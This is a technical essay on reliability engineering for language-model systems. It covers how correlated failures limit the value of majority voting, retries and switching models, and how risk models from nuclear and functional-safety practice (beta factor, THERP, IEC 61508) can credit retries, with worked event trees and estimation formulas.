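As the number of votes grows, each input comes closer to always succeeding or always failing, unless θ is exactly 0.5. Voting removes failures that a retry would usually have fixed and makes the rest behave like Bohrbugs.

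When several wrong answers are possible, the right answer only has to be more common than each of them to win the vote. If the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and three different wrong answers 20% each, a large vote will almost certainly be right, even though θ is 0.6. But if all the wrong runs gave the same answer, the vote would almost certainly be wrong. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves in general that a growing vote never settles on the right answer if some wrong answer is more likely.

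Wang and colleagues introduced this kind of voting for language models in 2022 and called it self-consistency. The model reasons through a problem several times, and the software keeps the most common final answer. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), voting raised the score of a model called Minerva on competition mathematics from 26.5% to 42.0%. The gains leveled off quickly as the number of sampled answers grew, while the chance that at least one of them was right kept rising.

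### Votes across easy and hard tasks

Consider again the component that receives 900 easy tasks, with a θ of 0.02, for every 100 hard ones, with a θ of 0.82. The table shows how many of the 1,000 tasks fail, and how likely a failed vote is to fail again if the system repeats the whole vote:

| Votes | Easy tasks failed | Hard tasks failed | Total | r for a repeated vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 82 | 100 | 0.68 |
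| 3 | 1.1 | 91.4 | 92.5 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 95.6 | 95.7 | 0.96 |
| 25 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 1.00 |

A majority vote over three answers removes nearly all failures on easy tasks but adds failures on hard ones. Adding more votes only increases the number of failures. With 25 votes, the component fails as often as with one, but always on the same tasks. A perfect checker with up to five attempts would leave only 37 tasks unsolved. *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) derives the same rise and fall in accuracy from a model with easy and hard queries.

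*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), a design for reliable agents, starts by assuming that runs with different random seeds fail independently, so that if one run fails with probability p, two runs both fail with probability p². This holds on any one input, but not across inputs of unequal difficulty. For the component above, a majority vote of five runs would fail on about 9 tasks in 1,000 under this assumption, but the true figure is 96. The paper also analyzes a weaker version of the assumption.

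### Predicting the value of a vote from two runs

*Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) shows how an engineer can estimate whether voting will help before using it, for tasks with two possible answers. The engineer runs every input in a test set twice and grades both answers. The share of inputs that fail twice estimates E[θ²], and the overall failure rate estimates the mean, μ. Dividing the first estimate by the second gives r.

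Liu proves exact limits on the accuracy of three votes from these two measurements. In terms of failures, they become

r + 2μ(1 − r)² / (1 − μ) ≤ (failure rate with three votes) / μ ≤ r(3 − 2r)

When r is below 0.5, the upper limit is less than 1, so three votes are certain to help. At a higher r, the result depends on how θ is spread across inputs. Most of the language models discussed so far had an r well above 0.5. One exception was Llama 3 70B on school mathematics, at 0.45.

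The lower limit is at least r, the share of failures that remains after one retry guided by a perfect checker. Three votes therefore cannot remove more failures than that retry, even though they use more runs.

The failure rate is harder to predict for very large votes. As the number of votes grows, it approaches the share of inputs with θ above 0.5, and two runs per input give little information about how many inputs have a θ just above or below 0.5.

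### Where voting stalls in practice

*Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) found that the gains from voting level off early with newer models, and that accuracy sometimes falls at high sample counts. It suggests reserving the method for difficult problems. But voting on a difficult problem helps only if the right answer is still the most common one.

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) tested majority voting on 198 graduate-level science questions, with 64 samples per question from each of two small models. Voting was less accurate than a single sample on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because a few questions gained a great deal. Many of the losses were small, since a question that the model answers correctly 10% of the time can lose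 at most 10 percentage points. However, a retry could have solved such a question, while a repeated vote probably won't.

Trusting a vote only when most of the samples agree didn't work as a safeguard for Bahuguna's models. On the questions with the highest agreement, the most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama. Both models are small and old, so these percentages probably don't apply to current ones.

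*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) examines majority votes by a model that checks other models' work. On the 19.8% of items that GPT-OSS-120B usually judged wrongly, its accuracy fell from 10.5% with one vote to 4.4% with five and 0% with nine. The 0% was inevitable because the paper selected these items using the same nine verdicts, so the results illustrate the arithmetic of majority voting well but don't test it independently.

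Concentrated failures are easier to find. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) generated about 100,000 versions of each of several school mathematics problems by changing the names and numbers. In one problem, the model has to work out how many of a juggler's golf balls are blue. The fraction of blue balls was 2/7 in 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures on this problem. For two other models, on different problems, a single value accounted for 81% and 86% of failures.

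Voting over more samples made this concentration stronger, because it filtered out the scattered errors. Kim, Gu and colleagues used the pattern to choose test inputs on which the model was likely to fail. For one model and problem, measuring the failure rate this way required 3.7 times fewer test inputs than random testing for a vote of four samples, and 16.4 times fewer for a vote of 16. An engineer who finds such a pattern can add a rule for it, such as sending fractions to a calculator.

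### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

When rerunning a program doesn't help on hard inputs, a different program might. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) explains why even programs written by teams that never communicate tend to fail on the same inputs.

Let θ(x) now be the probability that a program from a randomly chosen team fails on input x. The teams work independently, so two of their programs both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

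P(both fail) = E[θ²] = μ² + Var(θ)

This is the same formula as for a retry, with a new team in place of a new random draw. The programs fail independently only if every input is equally hard. Suppose that half of all teams mishandle a special case that makes up 1% of inputs, and that no team makes any other mistake. Each program then fails on 0.5% of inputs on average. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on one input in 40,000, but they do so on one in 400.

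The joint failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment fit this explanation, because some arose when several students overlooked the same special case. Hatton (2001), in *Exploring the Role of Diagnosis in Software Failure*, finds such results unsurprising because programmers keep making mistakes that have been well known for 10 or 20 years.

Eckhardt and Lee's θ(x), the probability that a randomly chosen program written to a given specification fails on input x, was nearly impossible to measure in 1985. Each program either fails on x or doesn't, so estimating θ(x) means paying many teams to write programs to the same specification. Knight and Leveson's 27 programs gave only a rough estimate for each input.

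Running the same input through a language model repeatedly gives an estimate of the model's probability of failing on that input. After 100 runs, the standard error is at most 0.05. The estimate applies to one model with one prompt and does not measure how difficult the input is for other models.

Failures can repeat on the same questions because some questions are harder, even if each failure is random. *MortarBench* (2026), a test of agents that process mortgage applications, asks each question about two different sets of documents. An error on the second set was 3.0 to 10.7 times as likely after an error on the first, depending on the model. The paper concludes that nearly all the errors come from false beliefs and not from chance. But in the mixture of easy and hard tasks above, the ratio is about 19, even though every failure comes from a random draw. The testers would need many runs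 on each question to tell false beliefs from differences in difficulty.

### What different methods can add

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the teams found the same inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software*, allowed for teams that use different methods, A and B, each with its own difficulty function. The probability that both programs fail becomes

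P(both fail) = E[θ_A × θ_B] = μ_A × μ_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If inputs that are hard for A tend to be easy for B, the two programs fail together less often than independent ones would.

The average of (θ_A − θ_B)² cannot be negative either, which gives

E[θ_A × θ_B] ≤ (E[θ_A²] + E[θ_B²]) / 2

A mixed pair is therefore at least as good as the average of an A pair and a B pair, but it can be worse than the better of the two. If A fails 10% of the time on every input and B fails 50% of the time, two A programs both fail on 1% of inputs, while both programs in a mixed pair fail on 5%.

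The overlap between two models' hard tasks makes a large difference. Suppose both models run on the same 1,000 tasks and each has 100 hard ones, with the same values of θ as before. Each model alone fails on 100 tasks.

| Hard tasks in common | Tasks that both models fail | Retry factor |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 67.6 | 1.5 |
| 50 | 35.6 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 0 | 3.6 | 28 |

Suppose two models each have 100 hard tasks out of 1,000. If both models have the same 100 hard tasks, adding the second model helps no more than running the first one again. If each model's hard tasks are an independent random tenth of the total, the expected overlap is 10 tasks.

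### Errors that models share

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on a HuggingFace leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

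Models from the same company agreed on more of their errors, and so did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. An engineer who chooses the most accurate model as a backup may therefore get one that makes many of the same mistakes. Some of this agreement may be harmless, because accurate models will also agree when a question's official answer is wrong.

Kim, Garg and colleagues measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. This matters for voting, because matching wrong answers can win a vote. A retry with a second model fails whenever that model is also wrong, whether or not the answers match. Shared errors also make models less reliable at checking each other. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model to grade others, it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given, and so overrated models that were less accurate than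 it was.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested voting across 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%.

Majority voting helps someone who doesn't know which model is best, so Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that it does not help is too strong. The 15 models averaged about 75% accuracy, and the vote did much better than a typical model. It lost to the best model partly because every model had an equal vote, including one that was right on only 57.7% of the questions. Someone who knows which model is best should use that model instead of the vote.

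At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so a perfect checker could have corrected most of the vote's errors. All 15 models failed the other five questions. Manrique and colleagues attribute these failures to causes such as ambiguous wording, disputed legal doctrine and a document the models had not received. Another model of the same kind would probably fail these questions too.

Coding agents also share failures on long tasks. When two of the ten models that Cuadron and Gupta tested both failed somewhere in the same chain of 20 requests, their first failures fell on the same request in 44.6% of cases, compared with 5.4% expected if the positions were independent. On the first attempt, all ten models failed on 44 of the 280 chains, and none failed on 46. If the models failed independently, fewer than one chain would be expected in each group.

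### Another sample or another model

In image editing, switching models helped much more than retrying the same one. FLUX.2 klein succeeded on only 15% of the edits it had just failed, but Cui and colleagues found another model that solved 45% of them. This gives switching a retry factor of about 1.8, compared with 1.18 for another sample from the same model.

The second model still did worse on edits that FLUX.2 klein had failed than it did on average. On one English benchmark, its success rate was 43.6% on those edits, compared with 73.3% overall. A risk model that used the overall rate would set r to 0.27 instead of 0.56.

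Whether to switch also depends on computing time. After one failure, another FLUX.2 klein attempt and a switch to the second model take almost the same computing time per success. After a second failure, FLUX.2 klein's time per success roughly doubles, so switching clearly takes less time. Comparing these times gives the best policy if one model's failures don't help predict whether the other will succeed. When the same edits are hard for both models, a system has to plan several attempts ahead.

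In coding, switching models helped less. Claude Opus 5.5 failed 93 of Cuadron and Gupta's 280 chains on its first attempt. The table shows how many of those 93 chains other models completed on their first attempts. The row for another Opus 5.5 attempt is an estimate from the beta distribution fitted earlier.

| Second attempt by | Chains completed, of 93 | r | Retry factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 27 | 0.71 | 1.4 |
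| GLM-5.3-Flash | 24 | 0.74 | 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 21 | 0.77 | 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 again (estimate) | about 20 | 0.78 | 1.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 | 0.84 | 1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9 | 0.90 | 1.1 |

If failures were independent, Fable 5 would have completed 48 of these chains. GLM-5.3-Flash and GPT-6 Astra each completed 143 of the 280 chains overall, but GLM-5.3-Flash completed more of those that Opus 5.5 had failed. Littlewood and Miller's covariance term would produce such a difference. But the numbers are small, and the estimate for another Opus 5.5 attempt ranges from 9 to 38, so the data don't show whether switching models works better here than sampling Opus 5.5 again.

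When a system escalates from a weak model to a strong one, a high retry factor may mean only that the first model was weak, so designers should compare the failures that remain. Opus 5.5 completed 89 of the 173 chains that Opus 4.8 failed, which leaves 84 failures and gives a retry factor of 2.1. Another attempt by Opus 4.8 would have a factor of only about 1.15. Starting with Opus 5.5 and falling back on Opus 4.8 gives a factor of 1.1 but leaves the same 84 failures. The order still affects cost, since starting with a cheap model saves money on the tasks it can do.

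The results are similar with more attempts. With one attempt each, the ten models completed 236 chains between them, while Opus 5.5 alone completed 235 with eight attempts. The ten models completed 261 with all 80 of their attempts. Opus 5.5 alone would complete about 259 with 80 attempts, if its beta fit holds that far.

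## Retry and redundancy credit in a risk model

A risk model needs to estimate how much each retry, vote and backup in a system reduces the risk of failure. Safety engineers faced the same problem with duplicated sensors and with successive errors by plant operators. The formulas they developed for machines and people closely match the one for repeated runs of a language model.

### Event trees and the beta factor

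An event tree starts with one event, such as a request reaching a system, and branches wherever something can succeed or fail. Each branch has a probability that depends on what happened earlier on its path. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of that path, and adding the probabilities of all paths with the same ending gives the probability of that ending. The conditional probabilities are difficult to choose because a second safeguard is often more likely to fail once the first has failed.

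Engineers call failures with a shared cause common-cause failures. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, describe the most widely used way to model them, the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. (It is unrelated to the beta distribution.) Suppose a safety system has several identical channels, such as sensors that can each shut down a plant. The model splits each channel's failure rate λ into two parts:

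λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ

The model separates failures of one channel alone from common-cause failures, which disable every channel at once. β is the probability that a given channel failure has a common cause.

Suppose that sensor failures stay hidden until the next test, and that the tests are a time τ apart. One sensor is then out of action on about λτ/2 of demands. For two sensors, either of which can shut down the plant, the figure is about

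[(1 − β)λτ]² / 3 + βλτ / 2

If λτ is 0.02, one sensor fails on 1% of demands. Two independent sensors both fail on 0.013%, a 75-fold improvement. If β is 5%, the two sensors both fail on 0.062%, a 16-fold improvement, and common causes account for four fifths of those failures. A majority vote among three sensors would change the independent-failure term but not the common-cause term.

Engineers often estimate β with a checklist. One that Humphreys proposed in 1987 gives values from 0.1% to 30%. The checklist in IEC 61508, an international safety standard for electronic systems, has 37 questions and gives values from 0.5% to 5% for the logic that processes signals, and from 1% to 10% for sensors and for devices such as valves. Rausand and Lundteigen report criticism that many of the questions are ambiguous and that nobody has explained the scores.

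They also list "same software" among the factors that expose several channels to one cause. If two channels run the same program on the same input and the program's only bugs are Bohrbugs, β is 1 for its failures. Failures in repeated runs of a language model are less correlated than that, but far more correlated than the checklist values for hardware would imply.

### THERP's levels of dependence

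Many analysts use the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) for human error. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis with Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (NUREG/CR-1278), by Guttmann and Swain, describes the method. An analyst arranges an operator's tasks in an event tree and judges how strongly failure at one task affects the next. The analyst assigns a higher level of dependence to tasks that are closely related or close together in time or space.

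Let k be the probability of failing the second task if the first has no influence on it. THERP has five equations for the probability of failing the second task after failing the first. The last two columns show the results when k is 1%:

| Level of dependence | Equation | Probability of a second failure | Retry factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 0.01 | 100 |
| Low | (1 + 19k) / 20 | 0.06 | 17 |
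| Moderate | (1 + 6k) / 7 | 0.15 | 6.6 |
| High | (1 + k) / 2 | 0.505 | 2.0 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, combine the five equations into one:

P(second failure, given the first) = a + (1 − a)k

Here a is the degree of dependence, which is 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. The repeat-failure probability derived earlier from differences in difficulty can be written the same way:

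r = μ + ρ(1 − μ) = ρ + (1 − ρ)μ

The two formulas are identical, with ρ in place of a and μ in place of k, but the failures can be linked for different reasons. In THERP, the first mistake may influence the second, as when an operator misunderstands the state of the plant. When a language model retries from a clean state, only the difficulty of the input links the two failures.

The beta factor can be compared directly with ρ and r. For two attempts, the beta-factor model gives r ≈ β + (1 − β)²μ, so β, ρ and r are nearly equal when failures are rare. The model is too pessimistic about long series of attempts because it assumes that a common-cause failure defeats every attempt. With β at 0.67, the beta-factor model predicts that Claude Opus 5.5 would leave at least 22% of BOBA-Bench's coding chains unfinished however often it tried, but it left 16% unfinished after eight attempts.

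Another measurement comes from *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), which ran a small coding agent eight times on each of 128 tasks. The agent never solved 83 of the tasks and always solved 10. Variation between runs of the same task was 34% of what it would have been if every run had had the same chance of success. This implies a ρ of about 0.66. The next table places that result and several earlier ones on THERP's scale:

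| Evidence | ρ | Level of dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Retries in Tandem's operating system | about 0.30 | Between moderate and high |
| Llama 3 models on mathematics | 0.41 to 0.61 | Close to high |
| Small coding agent, 128 tasks | 0.66 | Between high and complete |
| Claude Opus 5.5 on BOBA-Bench | about 0.67 | Between high and complete |
| FLUX.2 klein, editing images | 0.78 | Between high and complete |

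The value for Opus 5.5 is 7 to 130 times the β that the IEC 61508 checklist would give. However, it comes from a model that fails a third of the time, and failures may cluster more or less strongly in a component that fails 1% of the time. The levels can help check whether an assumption is plausible, but they can't replace a measurement.

THERP's own values also lack a documented basis, and the handbook recommended revising them when data became available. Yang and Park made a start with data from students who operated a simulated reactor. They estimated a as

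a = (c − k) / (1 − k)

where c is the share of students who failed the second action among those who failed the first. In one pair of actions c was 0.53. Yang and Park assumed a k of 0.001, which makes a 53%. But a third of students failed the second action overall, and if k were 0.33, a would be only 30%. They used an assumed value because the students' measured failure rates might already include the effects of earlier mistakes. This problem doesn't arise with a language model that starts each task afresh, because its first attempts measure μ directly.

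### One retry, then a human

Suppose a component gives a wrong result on 1% of requests and a checker misses 10% of wrong results. When the checker catches a wrong result, the system restores a clean state and retries once with new random numbers. The repeat-failure probability is 0.8. If the retry is also wrong and the checker catches it, the request goes to a human. To keep the tree small, assume the checker never rejects a right result.

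| Path | Calculation | Share of requests | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| First result right | 0.99 | 99.000% | Right result |
| First wrong and missed | 0.01 × 0.1 | 0.100% | Undetected error |
| First caught, retry right | 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.2 | 0.180% | Right result |
| First caught, retry wrong and missed | 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 | 0.072% | Undetected error |
| First caught, retry wrong and caught | 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 | 0.648% | Handover to a human |

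Undetected errors come to 0.172% of requests and handovers to 0.648%. The results are very different if an engineer assumes that the attempts fail independently, or if the system sends every detected failure straight to a human:

| Design and assumption | Undetected errors | Handovers |
|---|---|---|
| One retry, r = 0.8 | 0.172% | 0.648% |
| One retry, assuming independence (r = 0.01) | 0.101% | 0.008% |
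| No retry | 0.100% | 0.900% |

A company that assumed independence would receive 80 times as many handovers as it had planned for. It would also have 70% more undetected errors than it expected.

Compared with no retry, the retry reduces handovers by 0.252 percentage points and adds 0.072 points of undetected errors. It is therefore worthwhile only if an undetected error costs less than 3.5 times as much as a handover (0.252 / 0.072), leaving aside the cost of the retry itself. If the checker misses a share m of wrong results, the general break-even ratio is

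(1 − r(1 − m)) / (r × m)

When r is 0.01, this ratio is 991. Someone who assumed independence would therefore recommend the retry even if an undetected error were several hundred times as bad as a handover.

The tree also assumes that the checker is as reliable on the retry as on the first attempt. If the checker misses 30% of wrong results on retries, undetected errors rise to 0.316% and handovers fall to 0.504%, so a team monitoring only handovers would think the system had improved.

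The checker may share a cause of failure with the component. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, uses the term "common-cause component group" for components, usually similar, that have a high potential to fail from the same cause. All runs of one model belong in such a group, along with any checker that uses the same model. A tree that includes such a checker needs the checker's miss rate on that model's own mistakes, which may be higher than its average miss rate.

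Multiplying many small probabilities in longer trees can give an implausibly small result, so some nuclear analysts set a minimum for the joint probability of several human errors.

### Systematic failures in safety standards

IEC 61508 divides failures into random hardware failures, which come from physical degradation, and systematic failures. A systematic failure results from a mistake in design, manufacture or operation, and only a change to the design or procedure can remove its cause. Software doesn't wear out, so its faults cause systematic failures.

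The standard's probability calculations cover only hardware. The 61508 Association's *Fault Tolerant Systems* (2023) describes its reliability model as one of random hardware failures at constant rates. The IEC (2010), which publishes the standard, says the Part 6 method for common-cause failures covers those related to hardware. The checklist's β is therefore not an estimate of how often two copies of a program fail together.

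IEC 61508 deliberately assigns no probabilities to systematic failures. Instead, it rates each element's "systematic capability" by how thoroughly its developers worked to avoid and control such failures. Two identical devices in parallel get the same rating as one, but two devices with different designs can together get a rating one level higher, up to level 3 according to the chip manufacturer Microchip. Under this approach, running the same program a second time earns no credit for software faults.

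Failures caused by sampling occur at random, but the underlying defect is in the probabilities the model learned and resembles a systematic fault. They therefore don't fit neatly into either category.

Newer standards for AI add a third category to systematic errors and random hardware errors. ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024), which applies to AI in road vehicles, also covers "output insufficiencies". A worked example by BSI, the British standards body, applies this division to a component that recognizes traffic signs. It deals with errors that arise because the learned component isn't good enough at its job, on the assumption that developers handle hardware failures and platform faults elsewhere. A sampled wrong answer is an output insufficiency, but that classification doesn't determine how often the answer will recur.

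The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) covers AI in safety systems more generally. Its control measures include redundancy, ensembles, diversity and supervision functions that keep a system within safe limits. Nemko, a testing and certification company, notes that a technical report offers guidance and doesn't impose requirements. A developer therefore can't cite TR 5469 as authority for a particular amount of retry credit.

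Nemko describes TR 5469 as a foundation for a later specification, TS 22440. Part 3 of TS 22440, which gives examples of application, was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed a comment period on it in April 2026.

### Zero credit or measured credit

One response is to give retries no credit by setting r to 1 in the event tree, which results in undetected errors of 0.190% and handovers of 0.810%. Deleting the retry from the tree instead would underestimate undetected errors at 0.100%, because a retry gives the system another chance to accept a wrong result.

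Zero credit is simple and remains safe if the model or its inputs change. It also follows the established treatment of software, and it loses little accuracy when failures cluster strongly. If ρ is at least 0.5, the retry factor is at most 2, so setting it to 1 overstates the remaining failures by at most a factor of 2.

The main argument for measured credit is that a language model's failures are much easier to study than hardware failures. An engineer can run the same input hundreds of times in a day, whereas a common-cause failure of two sensors might take decades to appear. Zero credit also leaves out real recoveries, so the company in the example would prepare for 25% more handovers than it will receive. And because every retry policy gets the same zero credit, an engineer can't use it to compare retrying the same model with switching to a different one.

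Whether measuring r is practical depends mostly on how often the component fails, because only failures provide information about r. If r is about 0.8, estimating it to within 0.1 takes about 64 independent failures. A component that fails on 1% of tasks would need about 6,400 tasks, which is feasible. One that fails once in a million tasks would need about 64 million, and the system would probably change before the test finished.

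For components that fail often enough to measure r, the most defensible choice is the upper end of its confidence interval. This is cautious because a higher r increases both undetected errors and handovers in the event tree. If 80 of 100 independent failures recur on a retry, the 95% interval runs up to 0.87, which supports a retry factor of 1.15 instead of 1.25. For very rare failures, or for a safety claim that must still hold after the model changes, it is better to give retries no credit.

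Avoiding the assumption that failures are independent matters much more than choosing between zero and measured credit. If a component fails 1% of the time, independence implies a retry factor of 100, while the values of ρ measured for current language models would give a factor between 1 and about 2.

### Estimating r from repeated runs

To estimate r, an engineer collects inputs that resemble real use and runs each one several times, with new random numbers and a clean state each time. Suppose each input gets n runs, and let s be the number that fail on a given input. Then

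r = Σ s(s − 1) / ((n − 1) × Σ s)

Each sum covers all the inputs. r is the share of the other runs on the same input that also failed, averaged over all failed runs. If four inputs get five runs each and fail 5, 3, 0 and 0 times, r is (20 + 6) / (4 × 8), or 0.81. The overall failure rate is 8/20, or 0.40, so ρ is 0.69.

Statisticians call ρ the intraclass correlation coefficient, and *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) uses the same name. An engineer who calculates ρ from the variance of the tasks' average scores has to subtract the variance due to chance. If every task had a failure probability of 0.5 and got four runs, chance alone would make ρ look like 0.25 when it is 0.

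The event tree retries only failures that the checker has caught, so r should be estimated from failures of that kind. Rerunning failed inputs from production logs is an efficient way to do this, provided that someone first confirms that the results were wrong. Otherwise, false alarms would make the estimate much too low. If the checker in the example also rejected 5% of correct results, about 85% of the rejected results would be correct, and the estimate of r would be about 0.12 instead of 0.8.

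When a group of requests has few failures, an engineer can combine its retry data with the overall retry success rate. Cui and colleagues do this for image edits by supplementing each category's real retries with 20 imaginary ones that succeed at the overall rate. If 5 of 10 retries succeed in one category and the overall rate is 15%, the estimate for that category is (5 + 20 × 0.15) / 30, or 27%. This prevents a category from getting too much credit for a few lucky retries.

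Confidence intervals should treat all runs on one input as a cluster. Cuadron and Gupta went further and grouped their coding chains by software project, because chains from the same project resemble each other. They repeatedly drew projects at random with replacement, keeping all the results from each project together, to see how much the success rate varied. For Claude Opus 5.5, this gave a 95% interval of 61.3% to 71.9%. Treating the 2,240 attempts as independent would give an interval less than half as wide, from 64.7% to 68.7%.

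Repeating a test can give false confidence for the same reason. The small agent in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* solved 103 of 512 runs in one session and 97 in another. The totals were close because the agent kept solving and failing the same tasks. The standard deviation between sessions was about 1 percentage point on the same 128 tasks, but it would be about 3 points with a new sample of 128 similar tasks.

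*CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical reasoning from patient records, reports a measure that helps to identify persistent errors. It counts the cases in which every run gives the same verdict and separates those where the verdict is right from those where it is wrong. The benchmark excludes cases in which any run failed to produce a gradable verdict. A risk model should include those cases, since a missing verdict is also a failure for the user.

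If an input never fails in testing, the "rule of three" gives an upper limit on its failure probability, θ. The probability of n clean runs is (1 − θ)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when θ is about 3/n. After 300 clean runs on one input, each with new random numbers, an engineer can therefore be 95% confident that θ is below about 1%.

Those 300 runs give no information about other inputs. One clean run on each of 300 randomly chosen inputs would put the average failure rate, μ, below about 1%. With a ρ of 0.67, ten clean runs on each of 30 inputs are worth about 43 independent runs and put μ below roughly 7%.

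### When the estimate no longer applies

A measured r describes one model, with particular settings, on a particular mix of inputs, so a new version needs a new measurement even if it is better. *CausalDS* (2026), a test of how well agents reason about cause and effect in data, gave three models ten attempts at each of 45 tasks. GPT-6 Astra's success barely depended on the number of attempts, whereas two weaker models, GLM 5.3 and Qwen 3.6 35B, solved many more tasks when given several. A company that switched from one of the weaker models to Astra might have fewer failures but would have to remove most of its retry credit.

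An August draft of ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024) includes sections on periodically re-evaluating the safety argument and on re-approving a model after retraining. Changes to the prompt, the temperature or the software around the model can also alter r, so each is a reason to measure r again.

The mix of inputs can also change while the model stays the same. In the earlier example of easy and hard tasks, doubling the hard ones to 200 in 1,000 raises r from 0.68 to 0.75, so a risk model that updated only μ would still underestimate the remaining failures.

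Such changes affect some decisions less than they affect the estimates behind them. When Cui and colleagues planned retries with data from one image-editing benchmark and tested the plans on others, average success fell by at most about 1.3 percentage points. The plans remained useful, though r may have changed.

An attacker can make the average irrelevant by choosing inputs that usually fail. Suppose one such input has a θ of 0.9 for the system in the event tree, and the checker still misses 10% of wrong results. Without a retry, 9% of the attacker's requests end in an undetected error. With one retry, 16.3% do, because a detected failure on the first attempt gives the attacker a second. The system can prevent this increase by not retrying suspicious requests.

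Even a correct estimate can be falsely reassuring when a system handles many requests and a single undetected error is enough to cause serious harm. Cuadron and Gupta's coding agents failed on only 3% to 6% of requests at each step, but over 20 requests that rate was enough to explain why the agents finished just 28% to 56% of chains without a mistake.

In the event tree, 0.172% of requests end in an undetected error. If errors on different requests are independent, the probability of at least one in 1,000 requests is 82%, compared with 63% without the retry. Keeping that probability below 1% would require an undetected error rate below one in 100,000. More retries can't achieve this, because they don't remove the errors the checker misses on the first attempt. The company would need a more accurate component or a better checker.
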